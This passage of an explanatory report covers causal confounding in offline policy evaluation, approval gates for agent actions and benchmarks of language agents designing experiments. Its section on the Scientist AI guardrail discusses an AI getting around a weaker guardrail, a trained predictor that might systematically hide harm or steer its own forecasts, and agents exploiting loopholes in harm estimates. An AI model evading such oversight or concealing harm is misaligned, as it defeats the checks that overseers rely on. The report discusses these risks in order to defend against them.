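| How often doctors chose the action | Ratio for one decision | Largest factor by which it could be too low | Same factor over ten decisions |
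|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.25 | 9 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.45 | 41 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.495 | 56 |
| Almost never | Very large | Nearly 1.5 | Nearly 58 |

The last figure is 1.5¹⁰. A patient who appears to represent 1,000 others might represent many times more or far fewer. These are worst cases, in which the hidden factor pushes every decision in the same direction, as a lasting condition such as heart failure could. Influences that changed at random from one block to the next would tend to offset one another.

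Namkoong and colleagues illustrate the problem with an action that does nothing. A coin toss decides whether a patient is robust or frail. Robust patients always recover and frail ones never do, whatever the treatment. Doctors can tell them apart to some extent and treat robust patients slightly more often. The odds of treatment at each decision are √Γ to 1 for robust patients and 1 to √Γ for frail ones. (Their Γ compares two hidden conditions with each other, not with the recorded chance.) Among patients treated at all T decisions, robust patients outnumber frail ones by Γ^(T/2) to 1. With Γ = 1.5, this gives:

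| Decisions | Recovery if always treated, as estimated | Recovery if never treated, as estimated | Apparent effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | +10 points | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | +20 points | 0 |
| 5 | 73% | 27% | +47 points | 0 |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | +77 points | 0 |

Few people would notice a treatment bias of 55% against 45% in a single decision, but over ten steps it makes a useless plan look almost like a cure. Off-policy evaluation would converge to these estimates even with unlimited records.

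### Confounding at one decision only

Bounds that allow for confounding at every step soon become too wide to use. Namkoong and colleagues therefore study cases in which the hidden factor influences only one decision. In sepsis, that decision could be whether to start antibiotics on arrival, when the team knows little about the patient and relies on impressions. The team is then assumed to follow standard protocols based on recorded vital signs and laboratory results.

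A simple lower bound divides the weight of every good outcome by Γ and multiplies the weight of every bad one by Γ. This bound is too pessimistic for two reasons. Patients who received antibiotics have recorded outcomes, so the analyst has to assume the worst only about patients who did not receive them. The weights within that group must also average 1, because the number of patients is fixed.

To see the difference, score recovery as +1 and death as −1, and suppose half the patients received antibiotics and half of those recovered. Their average score is zero. With Γ = 2, the simple bound on the score if everyone received antibiotics is

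0.5 × (½) − 0.5 × 2 = −0.75

For the tighter bound, the worst average for the untreated patients counts deaths twice as much as recoveries, which gives (1 − 2) / (1 + 2) = −0.33. The treated half contributes its actual average of zero, so the bound is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.33) = −0.17. When outcomes depend on a long patient history, Namkoong and colleagues obtain the worst average by training a model to predict the outcome, penalizing errors Γ times as heavily when the outcome is worse than the prediction.

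Both bounds were tested on a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states. At each of up to five steps, the simulated doctors could use any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The main comparison was between a policy that started antibiotics immediately and one that did not, with both acting optimally afterwards. Starting immediately was in fact better, but standard evaluation exaggerated the benefit because the simulated doctors tended to give the first antibiotics to patients who were going to do well anyway.

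The researchers then raised the Γ used in the analysis until the bounds for the two policies met and the records were no longer enough to tell which policy was better. When the true Γ was 5, the tighter bounds met at 5.6 and the simple bounds at 1.75. An analyst who used the simple bounds and set Γ to its true value would therefore have had to abstain.

In a second simulation, of speech therapy for children with autism, standard evaluation would cause a false execution. Clinicians decided at week 12 which children should switch to a speech device, partly from impressions they did not record. Standard evaluation favoured the policy of switching slow responders even when that policy was worse than using the device from the start. At Γ = 2, the lower bound showed that confounding could account for the policy's whole apparent advantage. When the researchers changed the simulation so that the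 switching policy was better, the method could confirm its advantage up to Γ = 4.2.

The researchers designed both simulations so that confounding affected only one step. This is less likely to be true of real fluid doses, because doctors reconsider them repeatedly at the bedside. Namkoong and colleagues say that even two to five confounded decisions would need a new method, since the calculation would then involve products of unknown quantities.

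### Confounding without memory

Some processes have no natural end, such as managing a chronic illness or a fleet of servers. Multiplying weights along such a process would eventually make any bound useless. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the product by reweighting states instead of whole histories. Each recorded state's weight is how much more or less often the new policy would visit it than the old one did. In the long run, visits to a state must balance the flow into it from other states, which limits the possible weights. Γ limits how far hidden factors can distort each flow. The method gives a lowest and highest long-run average reward, and every value between them is compatible with the records and the assumptions.

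This works only if the confounding is "memoryless", which roughly means that past actions do not affect the hidden factor. A factor that varies randomly and independently at each step qualifies. If earlier actions can change the hidden factor without limit, the bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative". Sepsis treatment can violate the condition because earlier doses of fluid can create a confounder for later ones. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and a doctor who hears it through a stethoscope may reduce the next dose without recording why.

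Kallus and Zhou also count fixed traits, such as a patient's socio-economic status, as memoryless. This assumption seems safe only if the trait does not change how patients respond to treatment. Otherwise, a new policy will move some patients towards better states more than others, and a single weight per state will not describe both groups.

### The causal Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning usually relies on the Bellman equation, which states that an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the best that can follow. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that gives a lower bound on this worth despite hidden confounding. In slightly simplified notation, it is

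Q(s, x) = P(x | s) × [R(s, x) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, x) × V(s′)] + [1 − P(x | s)] × [r_min + γ × V_min]

The terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q(s, x) | Lower bound on the total future reward from taking action x in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards |
| P(x \| s) | How often the people or program in the records chose x in state s |
| R(s, x) | Average recorded reward after they did |
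| γ | Discount factor between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight |
| P(s′ \| s, x) | How often state s′ came next in those records, with Σ adding up over all the states that could come next |
| V(s′) | The highest Q available in state s′ |
| r_min | The lowest reward possible at one step |
| V_min | The lowest V of any state |

The equation uses the recorded outcomes for the share of cases in which someone took the action. For the rest, it assumes the lowest reward followed by a move to the worst state. The bounds computed from logs alone in the cholesterol drug case apply the same reasoning to a single action. This approach doesn't require choosing a Γ. A policy that maximises Q does at least as well as its bound in any environment compatible with the records.

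The drawback is that the equation strongly favors common practice. Suppose doctors gave a vasopressor in 15% of cases and 90% of those patients survived, while 60% of the others did. If this is the last decision and survival is the only reward, the bound is 0.15 × 90% = 13.5% for giving the drug and 0.85 × 60% = 51% for withholding it. The equation therefore favors withholding the drug, mainly because doctors usually withheld it.

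Hidden confounding loosens the bounds more for longer plans. Suppose doctors chose the planned action 80% of the time at each of ten decisions, all patients whose treatment always matched the plan survived, and nobody survives from the worst state. The lower bound on survival for the whole plan is then 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If doctors had chosen the planned action 95% of the time, the bound would be 60%.

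In October 2025, Li and colleagues combined the equation with a deep neural network and tested it on 12 Atari video games. An expert program played with the full screen visible. The learner watched the expert's games with part of the screen masked. In the tennis-like game Pong, the mask hid the opponent, so shots to the centre looked better than they were, because the expert played them only when the opponent was out of position. After a million steps of training, the scores, scaled so that random play is 0 and the expert is 1, were:

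| Learner | Average score over 12 games |
|---|---|
| Causal Bellman equation | 1.04 |
| Standard method, playing the masked games itself | 0.13 |
| Standard method, watching the expert | 0.10 |
| Standard method with memory, watching the expert | 0.09 |

The causal learner beat the expert in 7 of the 12 games. In Pong it won 21 to 0, while the standard methods lost almost every point.

These results are impressive, but the games suited the method. Li and colleagues masked features, such as the score, that the expert used but a player could win without. But a doctor's unrecorded impressions may be essential to choosing the right dose. The comparison also stopped at a million steps, while the standard learner that played for itself usually began to improve after about three million.

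The lower bound is also less reliable with a neural network. The program estimates the worst next state by sampling states at random, so it can miss the worst one and set the bound too high. The equation also assumes that the environment draws the hidden factor independently at every step. Pong does not seem to satisfy this, since the opponent's position in one frame depends on its position in the previous one. The games are therefore evidence that the method can learn good policies, but they do not test its guarantee.

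### Missing inputs and new hospitals

A confounder can be in the records but unavailable to the policy when it runs. A hospital might record patients' socio-economic status but forbid a treatment program from using it. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, October 2026) shows that the new policy's value is still identifiable if the records contain every confounder and there is enough overlap. The new policy's probability of each action depends only on the information available when it runs, but the analyst must calculate the old policy's probability from everything in the records.

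To see why, suppose that in the restart example the logs do include severity but the agent will not see it, and the proposed policy is to restart every time. Engineers restarted in 80% of mild incidents and 20% of severe ones, so each restart gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 if the incident was mild and 1/0.2 = 5 if it was severe. The 320 recoveries from mild incidents and 20 from severe ones then count as 320 × 1.25 + 20 × 5 = 500 out of 1,000, which is the correct 50%. If a developer deletes the severity column because the agent cannot use it, every restart gets a weight of 2, and the estimate is again the misleading 68%.

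In simulations with five decisions, policies learned without the withheld variables got worse as confounding increased, and their 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The corrected method stayed close in performance to a policy given all the variables. In an Alzheimer's disease simulator, the correction made little difference. Letting the policy use the patient's disease subtype when choosing treatment raised its value by 6.05 (95% interval 5.58 to 6.53), while the other five withheld variables added almost nothing. An operator could use a comparison like this to decide which input is worth supplying to an agent.

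The AI Clinician was trained on records of Boston patients treated up to 2012, so its advice could also be wrong for a hospital with different patients or routines. In another October paper, Liao and colleagues combine records from several places, none of which is sufficient alone. One hospital's records might contain an instrument, and another's might contain a proxy, a recorded variable that partly reflects the hidden confounder. A causal graph marks which mechanisms differ between the hospitals, so the analyst knows which estimates carry over from one to another. The method then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value, allowing for sampling error. For a series of decisions, the proofs assume that a patient's state changes roughly linearly, with bell-shaped noise, which is a strong assumption in intensive care.

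### Approving steps or approving the plan

When an agent proposes a ten-step plan, the gate can check each step as it comes or check the plan as a whole. Steps that are safe individually can be harmful together. Suppose a database has two copies, and engineers have often taken one offline for maintenance without trouble. An agent plans to take both offline. In the logs, each command looks safe on its own because the other copy was always running. But the plan's safety depends on the outcome under do(T₁=1, T₂=1), and the logs contain no such case. A gate that checked the whole plan would find no overlap and would not approve it based on the logs.

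Checking each step on its own can also block good plans. Shutting down a service to repair it looks harmful if the gate evaluates only the shutdown. The value of an early step depends on the steps that follow, and in the logs the engineers, not the agent, chose those steps.

Statistical errors also accumulate. If a gate such as CIVeX limits the probability of a false execution to 5% per proposal, the probability of at least one false execution in ten proposals could be as high as 50%, or about 40% if the errors are independent. To keep that probability at or below 5% for a ten-step plan, the gate could allow 0.5% per step.

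For hidden confounding, the number of confounded steps matters more than the length of the plan. If a program made eight of the ten logged decisions using only recorded inputs, those eight add no hidden confounding once the gate adjusts for the inputs. With Γ = 1.5 for the other two, the weights could be wrong by a factor of at most 1.5² = 2.25, compared with nearly 58 if engineers had made all ten by eye. The gate could also split the plan at points where the operator can restore the earlier state. It would approve the steps up to the first such point, observe the actual result and evaluate the rest from there, so each bound covers only a few decisions.

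## The Scientist AI guardrail: bounding harm across many possible explanations

CIVeX relies on the graph that a developer commits, so a single missing double-headed edge can lead it to approve a harmful action. Scientist AI, a research programme from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, aims to avoid depending on one graph. The approach is to keep many theories of how the world works, weight each by how well it explains the data, and block an action if harm is too likely under those theories.

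Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* addresses the danger of an AI making confidently wrong predictions about harm. An AI can make such errors if it settles on one explanation of its data when another fits equally well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) therefore proposes a system that considers every plausible explanation and answers questions instead of pursuing goals. This system could serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's output when the estimated probability of harm passes a threshold. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI could not easily get around it.

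### Weighing theories by their fit to the data

The mathematics comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* A theory, written τ, gives a probability to every possible dataset and to harm from every possible action. A structural causal model could serve as one. The weight of a theory after seeing data D is its posterior:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) × P(D | τ) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all theories)

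P(τ) is the prior, the theory's weight before any data are seen, and P(D | τ) is the probability the theory assigned to the observed data. Suppose that under one theory a service's chance of recovering after a restart is 80%, under another it is 50%, and the two have equal priors. If 8 of 10 restarted services recover, the first theory's weight rises to 87%.

The researchers compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm fails if the member who is right is in the minority. Using the highest estimate is safe, but then one far-fetched theory can block everything. They look for a middle course, a theory that is cautious but still plausible. Take three theories:

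| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 40% | 4.0% |

The average probability of harm is 0.6% + 1.5% + 4.0% = 6.1%. A gate with a 10% limit would allow the action if it used this average, but block it if it used theory 3.

### A bound for independent data

When each record is an independent draw from the same unchanging process, the weight of the true theory tends to 100% as records accumulate. This requires that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that no two of them give the same probabilities to all data.

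To bound the harm, the gate picks the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm, which is theory 3 in the table. Once the true theory has more weight than any other, the chosen theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's. Any other theory has less weight, so its product can only match or exceed the true theory's if its probability of harm is at least as high.

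The result guarantees that some number of records is enough but does not give the number, which depends on how differently the theories predict the data. Each record raises the logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's weight to a rival's by, on average, the relative entropy between their predictions, which measures how much they differ.

### A bound for dependent data

An agent's records usually depend on one another, because the agent learns from each outcome and changes what it does next. The true theory may then never dominate, but Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its weight never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 10% and δ is 5%, the weight stays at or above 0.5% with at least 95% probability, however long the gate runs.

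The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's weight, which does not increase on average from one record to the next. The researchers compare this to a share price that offers no expected profit. The chance that such a price ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it after the rise.

The gate ranks the theories by weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction κ of the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory in this plausible set. In the example, setting κ to 5% keeps all three theories and gives an estimate of 40%. Raising κ to 15% removes theory 3, and the estimate falls to 5%.

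If κ is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set and the gate never underestimates harm. This version holds from the first record and allows theories that make identical predictions. But a developer who doesn't know which theory is true also doesn't know its prior, and must assume a minimum value for it. As with Γ, the data cannot confirm this assumption.

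### Slot machines that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds in a simulation with ten slot machines. Each machine has ten yes/no features that the agent can see. Its average payout is the number of "yes" features it shares with a hidden pattern. There are 1,024 possible patterns, and each is a theory with the same prior probability. If a payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit equals the expected average payout of the best machine, so seeking high payouts conflicts with safety.

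Each episode lasted at most 25 plays, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. The gates blocked any play whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a threshold:

| Gate | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the true pattern | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |
| Averages over the theories | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds |
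| Plausible set, κ near 0 | Few explosions, but blocks almost every play and earns little |
| Plausible set, κ near 1 | Rarely blocks a play, so explosions are frequent |
| Bound for independent data | About as conservative as the plausible set with a low κ |

Even the gate that used the true risk failed when it allowed a 10% risk per play, because taking that risk on each of 25 plays gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. With κ in the middle range, the plausible set did about as well as averaging, though it sometimes had more explosions and lower payouts.

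Each pattern has a prior of 1/1,024, so the guarantee gives no assurance unless κ is below about 0.001. In a separate test, at larger values of κ, the plausible set overestimated harm more often than the guarantee required, but mostly for safer machines. When the true chance of an explosion was 50%, a gate with a large κ usually underestimated that chance.

The experiment had no hidden confounder, because the agent chose its plays using only recorded information. Patterns that predicted the same payouts for every machine also implied the same explosion risk, so it didn't matter that the data could not distinguish them.

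### The guardrail rule in the 2026 paper

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail built around the Predictor, a neural network that would learn to estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data would present most text as a record that someone made a claim, and the Predictor would have to infer separately whether the claim was true.

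In the version dated 14 July 2026, the guardrail compares the probability of a specified harm H if it releases an output with the probability if it abstains:

increase = log-odds(H | do(release)) − log-odds(H | do(abstain))

The guardrail withholds the output if the increase in the log-odds of harm reaches a set threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a rise from 1% to 2% counts as 0.70 and a rise from 40% to 50% as 0.41. A threshold of 0.5 would block the first and allow the second. The rule is strict about rare harms but can allow a large absolute increase in the probability of a common one. The rule also depends on the assumption that abstaining is the safe default. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs a separate analysis where inaction is also risky.

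This rule averages over theories rather than using the most cautious plausible one. It therefore lacks the 2024 paper's protection when the correct theory has little weight, although a low threshold can partly compensate.

The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that systematically hides harm. The probability of this is at most the product of two factors. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training losses at the start, and the second is the most that training could increase such a share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates and nothing in the training rewards them. In their example, a chatbot guardrail would have to make 10,000 specific errors to cause serious harm. If 1% of Predictors make each error,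 independently of the others, the share that makes all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present the independence as a heuristic and have not measured either factor.

Hidden confounding can produce coordinated errors without a tendency to deceive. A gate that relies on the restart logs approves every harmful restart. The theorem does not cover this, because it measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm. If that estimate is low for a harmful restart, approving the restart does not count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, and they treat as a separate question whether the data are enough to recognise the relevant hazards. They also exclude deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, the safety of agents built on the Predictor and interactions between several Predictors.

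### Two theories that the logs cannot separate

Neither paper works through an example with confounded logs, but the formulas can be applied to the two restart models from the eBay case. Model A has hidden severity and an effect of −10 points, while model B has no confounding and an effect of +26. Both models assign the same probability P(D | τ) to any set of logs, so their relative weights stay the same as in the prior, however many logs the gate receives.

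The independent-data bound does not apply, because it requires theories that predict different data. The dependent-data bound does apply if κ is small enough. Suppose model A is true. An averaging gate executes when the weighted average effect is positive, and a cautious gate refuses if any model in the plausible set predicts harm. With κ at 5%, the verdicts are:

| Prior weight of model A | Average effect | Averaging gate | Cautious gate | Weight of model A after a small trial |
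|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −6 points | Refuse | Refuse | 99.8% |
| 50% | +8 points | Execute | Refuse | 98% |
| 10% | +22 points | Execute | Refuse | 86% |
| 1% | +26 points | Execute | Execute | 37% |

The averaging gate executes the harmful restart unless model A has at least 72% of the weight. If H is a failure to recover and the models have equal weight, the 2026 rule also allows the restart, because the average probability of H is 41% with a restart and 49% without. The cautious gate refuses the restart unless model A's prior is below 5%. But if model B is true, refusing leads to 26 fewer recoveries per 100 incidents.

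The last column shows how a randomised trial changes the weights. Typical results from a trial with 30 restarts and 30 incidents left alone would multiply the odds on model A by about 57. The averaging gate would then refuse in the first three rows but still execute in the last, where overcoming the prior would take a larger trial.

Both papers acknowledge that data may not distinguish between theories. In the 2024 paper, one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the recording works, their relative weights stay at the prior ratio. A small enough κ will probably keep both in the plausible set, so a gate can block tampering with the records if the first theory counts tampering as harm. The 2026 paper notes that data cannot show whether a mass in kilograms determines the mass in pounds or the other way round. It also says that when a harmful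 mechanism is uncertain, the posterior represents that uncertainty and the guardrail should take it into account. In the restart case, however, the averaging gate does so and still executes the action at equal weights.

### Where the prior comes from

The 2026 paper suggests a broad prior that favours theories with short descriptions. Such a prior would tend to favour model B, which needs three numbers: how often engineers restart, and the recovery rates with and without a restart. Model A needs seven, because it also specifies how common mild incidents are and how the other rates depend on severity. A preference for simplicity can therefore give less weight to theories that include hidden confounders.

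Many other confounded models also fit the logs, so their combined weight may be large even if each weight is small. The cautious gate can then be less safe than the averaging gate. Suppose model B has 20% of the weight and 100 variants of model A share the other 80%, with 0.8% each. The average effect is about −3 points, so the averaging gate blocks the action. But with κ at 5%, none of the variants is in the plausible set, and the cautious gate allows it. For a 95% guarantee, κ would have to be below 0.04%, because each variant has a prior of 0.8%.

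A Scientist AI would have evidence beyond the restart logs. Manuals, interviews and trials at other companies could all show that engineers judge severity by eye, which would raise the weight of model A. The prior determines the outcome only if none of the available evidence distinguishes between the theories.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that nobody can calculate an exact posterior over so many theories from finite data. Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power. Short of that limit, they recommend wider safety margins and more abstention. These measures handle uncertainty that the Predictor reports, but if the prior gives model A only 1% of the weight, the gate gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

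A capable Predictor could also learn to make its own forecasts come true. To guard against this, the proposed training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards a Predictor for what happens after it answers. The Predictor can still learn from those consequences in a later training run, as ordinary observations. It might also contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal. Requiring it to reason through explicit statements in ordinary language partly addresses this problem, but the researchers concede that the rest remains unsolved.

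Separate, auditable code could search, use tools and run experiments, with the Predictor checking each action. This is the reply to another possible objection, that a system that only answers questions cannot compete with agents that do these things. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of an agent built this way for later work. They also acknowledge that many individually acceptable outputs could add up to a large risk, so a deployment would need an overall risk budget divided among its decisions, much like the error limit for a ten-step plan.

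### Compared with a committed graph

With many theories, omitting a double-headed edge from one need not determine the decision, because another theory can include it. But an explanation missing from every theory is as dangerous as an edge missing from a committed graph. CIVeX can already spread this risk across several candidate graphs, any of which can block an action. The Bayesian approach also weights the graphs, so evidence can gradually rule out a far-fetched one that would otherwise block the action forever.

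The same formula applies to experimental results and logs, so the posterior combines both. After a trial, CIVeX instead estimates the effect from the trial data alone. If the theories share mechanisms across actions, a trial of restarts on one service could also change the estimate for a similar service.

These advantages require far more computation. Ten recorded variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, even without hidden common causes. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the posterior, but they note that finding the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. Their open problems include how to limit over-caution and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of harm. They suggest that a mentor could help limit over-caution by demonstrating safe behaviour.

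A Bayesian gate is also harder to audit than one that commits to a single graph. An engineer can inspect that graph and object that severity is missing, but a prior spread over millions of theories contains no single claim to check. For a decision as small as a service restart, an operator could instead write down a few graphs, give each a weight and calculate the verdicts exactly.

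## Can AI agents run the experiments themselves?

A graph or a set of weighted theories can show that a gate needs an experiment, but someone still has to design the trial, run it and interpret the result. An operator whose agents propose hundreds of different actions may want a language agent to do this work. The agent would have to recognize when the existing data cannot answer the question, design a trial to answer it, and interpret the result correctly. In the service restart example, it would have to suspect that engineers chose when to restart based on something the logs didn't record, assign restarts at random, and include enough incidents to detect a 10-point harm.

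Researchers tested these skills in several 2026 benchmarks, all of them simulations in which the true causes are known.

### Misleading data in a drone game

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested 30 language models on designing drones. The agent sets the strength of seven components, such as the engine and the antenna, and can try out 200 drones in up to ten batches. It then submits a final design and is scored on the share of 1,000 drones of that design that survive. A structural causal model hidden from the agent generates the weather, the enemy attacks and the damage.

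The 14 scenarios belong to two families. The first has selection bias, which arises when the outcome affects which cases appear in the data. The agent sees damage only on drones that return. A working antenna helps enemies find a drone, so the drones that return tend to have broken antennas. An agent that strengthens the antenna in response loses more drones. The second family has a hidden confounder, electromagnetic interference, which affects both how high drones fly and whether they fail.

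| Player | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Best possible design | About 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the best model | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with default effort | 66.8% |
| Random trials, analysed by a language model | 57.5% |
| Random design | 52.0% |

The gap between the models' designs and the best possible one exaggerates the models' failings, because finding the best design requires knowing the hidden rules. With 20 drones per batch, the difference in survival between two batches has a standard error of about 13 points, nearly as large as that gap. None of the four simple baselines shows what a competent statistician could do with the same 200 drones, so it is unclear how much better a good experimenter would do.

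The agents' written explanations are stronger evidence. Three other language models graded them, and only 5–7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning. Among designs that had done well in trials (75–85% survival), those from sessions that earned full credit for causal reasoning gained 3 points in the final evaluation, while the rest lost 4.5. A loss like that is typical when an agent picks whichever batch was luckiest. In 9.7% of the antenna sessions, the agent found the correct, low antenna setting and then submitted a high one.

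When Chen and colleagues removed the selection bias, average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5%, which suggests agents often fail to notice misleading data. However, the game requires at least one trial batch, so it does not test whether an agent would ask for an experiment unprompted. The CausalDS exams come closer, because the agents had to abstain when the graph did not identify an effect.

### Interventions that did not help

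*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, September 2026) tests whether agents can use a few interventions to work out a causal graph. Each agent received a small dataset with four to seven variables. It could then set one variable at a time to a chosen value and see how the others responded. Its budget was the smallest number of interventions that could determine every arrow in the graph, plus up to two extra.

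The main score, F1, combines the share of submitted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the agent finds. The baseline was PC, a standard algorithm that infers arrows from which variables are statistically independent. A simple rule chose PC's interventions.

| Method | Submitted arrows that were correct | True arrows found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with interventions | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% |
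| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| Random graph | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% |

The arrows the two models submitted were about as likely to be correct as those in a random graph. Sonnet scored higher when it could only observe (36.1%) than when it could also intervene, though this difference may be due to chance. Giving them tools for calculating correlations and testing independence did not help either, because the models then ran more tests and intervened less.

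Deb and colleagues present these results as a calibration of the benchmark. Random graphs scored well because the true graphs had many arrows. Each difficulty level had only eight instances. Sonnet also beat PC on the two levels with the least data. No variable was hidden, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can design and interpret experiments, but not whether it can notice a hidden confounder.

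### Supplied experiments and self-designed ones

The most detailed evidence on experimental design comes from a November paper, *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). It tested 13 models from five companies in a simulated version of A/B testing, the method websites use to compare two versions of a page. The agent has to find which variables directly cause an outcome and how large each effect is. The variables have random names, so background knowledge is no help.

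The agent has a fixed budget for observations and experiments, and an experiment uses more of it than an observation does. In an experiment, the agent sets one or more variables to different values in two randomly chosen groups. To measure a direct effect, it should change one variable and hold the others fixed. Liu and colleagues call this a controlled experiment. If the other variables can change in response, the experiment measures the total effect, including any influence that passes through them.

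Liu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on parts of the task separately:

| What Sonnet received | Result |
|---|---|
| A full set of controlled experiments | Found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases |
| A full set of uncontrolled experiments | Found exactly the right causes in 9 of 15 cases |
| The true graph, with only the effects left to measure | Ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts |

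When Sonnet had to design the sequence of experiments itself, its mean error in effect size rose from 0.11 to 0.32, counting only causes it had identified correctly. That is a large error, since the benchmark's scoring uses 0.5 as the smallest effect an agent should detect. The gap between 14 and 9 is less certain because there were only 15 cases.

Across 3,779 scored runs by all the models, 94.5% of the errors arose before the agent interpreted its final evidence. This figure is high partly because the scoring assigns each error to the earliest step that failed, so an agent that never tests a variable cannot be scored as misreading the result. The scoring also treats a variable as untested if the agent judged it from observations alone. The figure therefore shows that agents often fail to collect the right evidence, but not that they would have interpreted it correctly.

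Ordinary statistics can solve the task. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that runs one controlled experiment per candidate variable and applies a standard significance test, corrected for testing many variables. It found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials on the default budget.

They also tried several ways to improve the agents:

| Change | Runs with exactly the right causes | Controlled experiments |
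|---|---|---|
| Budget 125 times larger | Up from 17% to 78% | None until the largest budget, then in 15% of runs |
| Limit on the number of cases per purchase | Up from 21% to 64% | Up from 22% to 73% of runs |

With a larger budget, agents tested more variables but still rarely held the others fixed. The limit on purchases in effect set the sample size for the agent, and it worked best at seven cases, close to the number a properly sized comparison needed.

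A written five-step procedure also helped. With it, three models that had never run controlled experiments ran 2.7 to 4.5 per session and found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra ran such experiments without being told to and reached 100%.

Agents with basic statistical tools and the default budget got better results than agents without tools on a budget 125 times larger. They mostly analysed observations, which use little of the budget. This is safe here because every variable in the simulation is visible, but analysing the restart logs the same way would produce the misleading +26 points.

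The benchmark has limited implications for a gate, which usually needs the total effect of an action, so leaving other variables free to respond is often correct. Suppose a restart directly raises recovery by 5 points, but the connections it drops lower recovery by 15. A controlled experiment that kept the connections open would measure only the 5-point gain, when imposing a restart would lower recovery by 10 points overall. Sonnet's failure to run controlled experiments therefore suggests that it does not match the design to the question, but it might still get a restart trial right.

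The benchmark's sample sizes are also unrealistically small. About seven cases are enough for a typical comparison, whereas the restart trial needs 385 incidents in each group. An agent could do well on the benchmark and still run a trial too small to detect a modest harm.

### Repairs without a diagnosis

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), another November preprint, tested whether agents can explain what their experiments reveal. Each simulated network had 20 genes and one hidden fault. The agent could raise, lower or block a gene's activity, or activate an outside signal, and then measure three traits. It had to name the fault before attempting a repair.

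| Model | Repair score | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 7.5% |

A repair can compensate for a fault without removing it, as when adding memory to a server hides a leak for a while. A gate can approve a repair without a diagnosis, because a randomised trial measures the repair's effect even if nobody understands how it works. The diagnosis matters when the operator wants to use the repair elsewhere or needs to know how long it will last.

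The available experiments could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 networks, so a lack of evidence does not explain the poor diagnoses. The agents chose experiments poorly. In sessions where several faults could explain the first symptoms, 24.1% of the agents' experiments could distinguish the true fault from a rival, compared with 19.2% of experiments picked at random. Even so, 91% of these sessions included at least one such experiment, and only 30% of the sessions that included one ended with the right diagnosis.

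To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same records of past experiments, with varying amounts of help:

| Help given with the record | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two possible faults and the results each would predict | 88–100% |
| Two possible faults only | 51–74% |
| None | 37–77% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long record but had more difficulty working out what result each fault would have produced. Sonnet did well with the supplied experiments in *Causal Discovery Bench*, probably because each experiment directly answered a question about one variable, so Sonnet did not have to trace consequences through a network.

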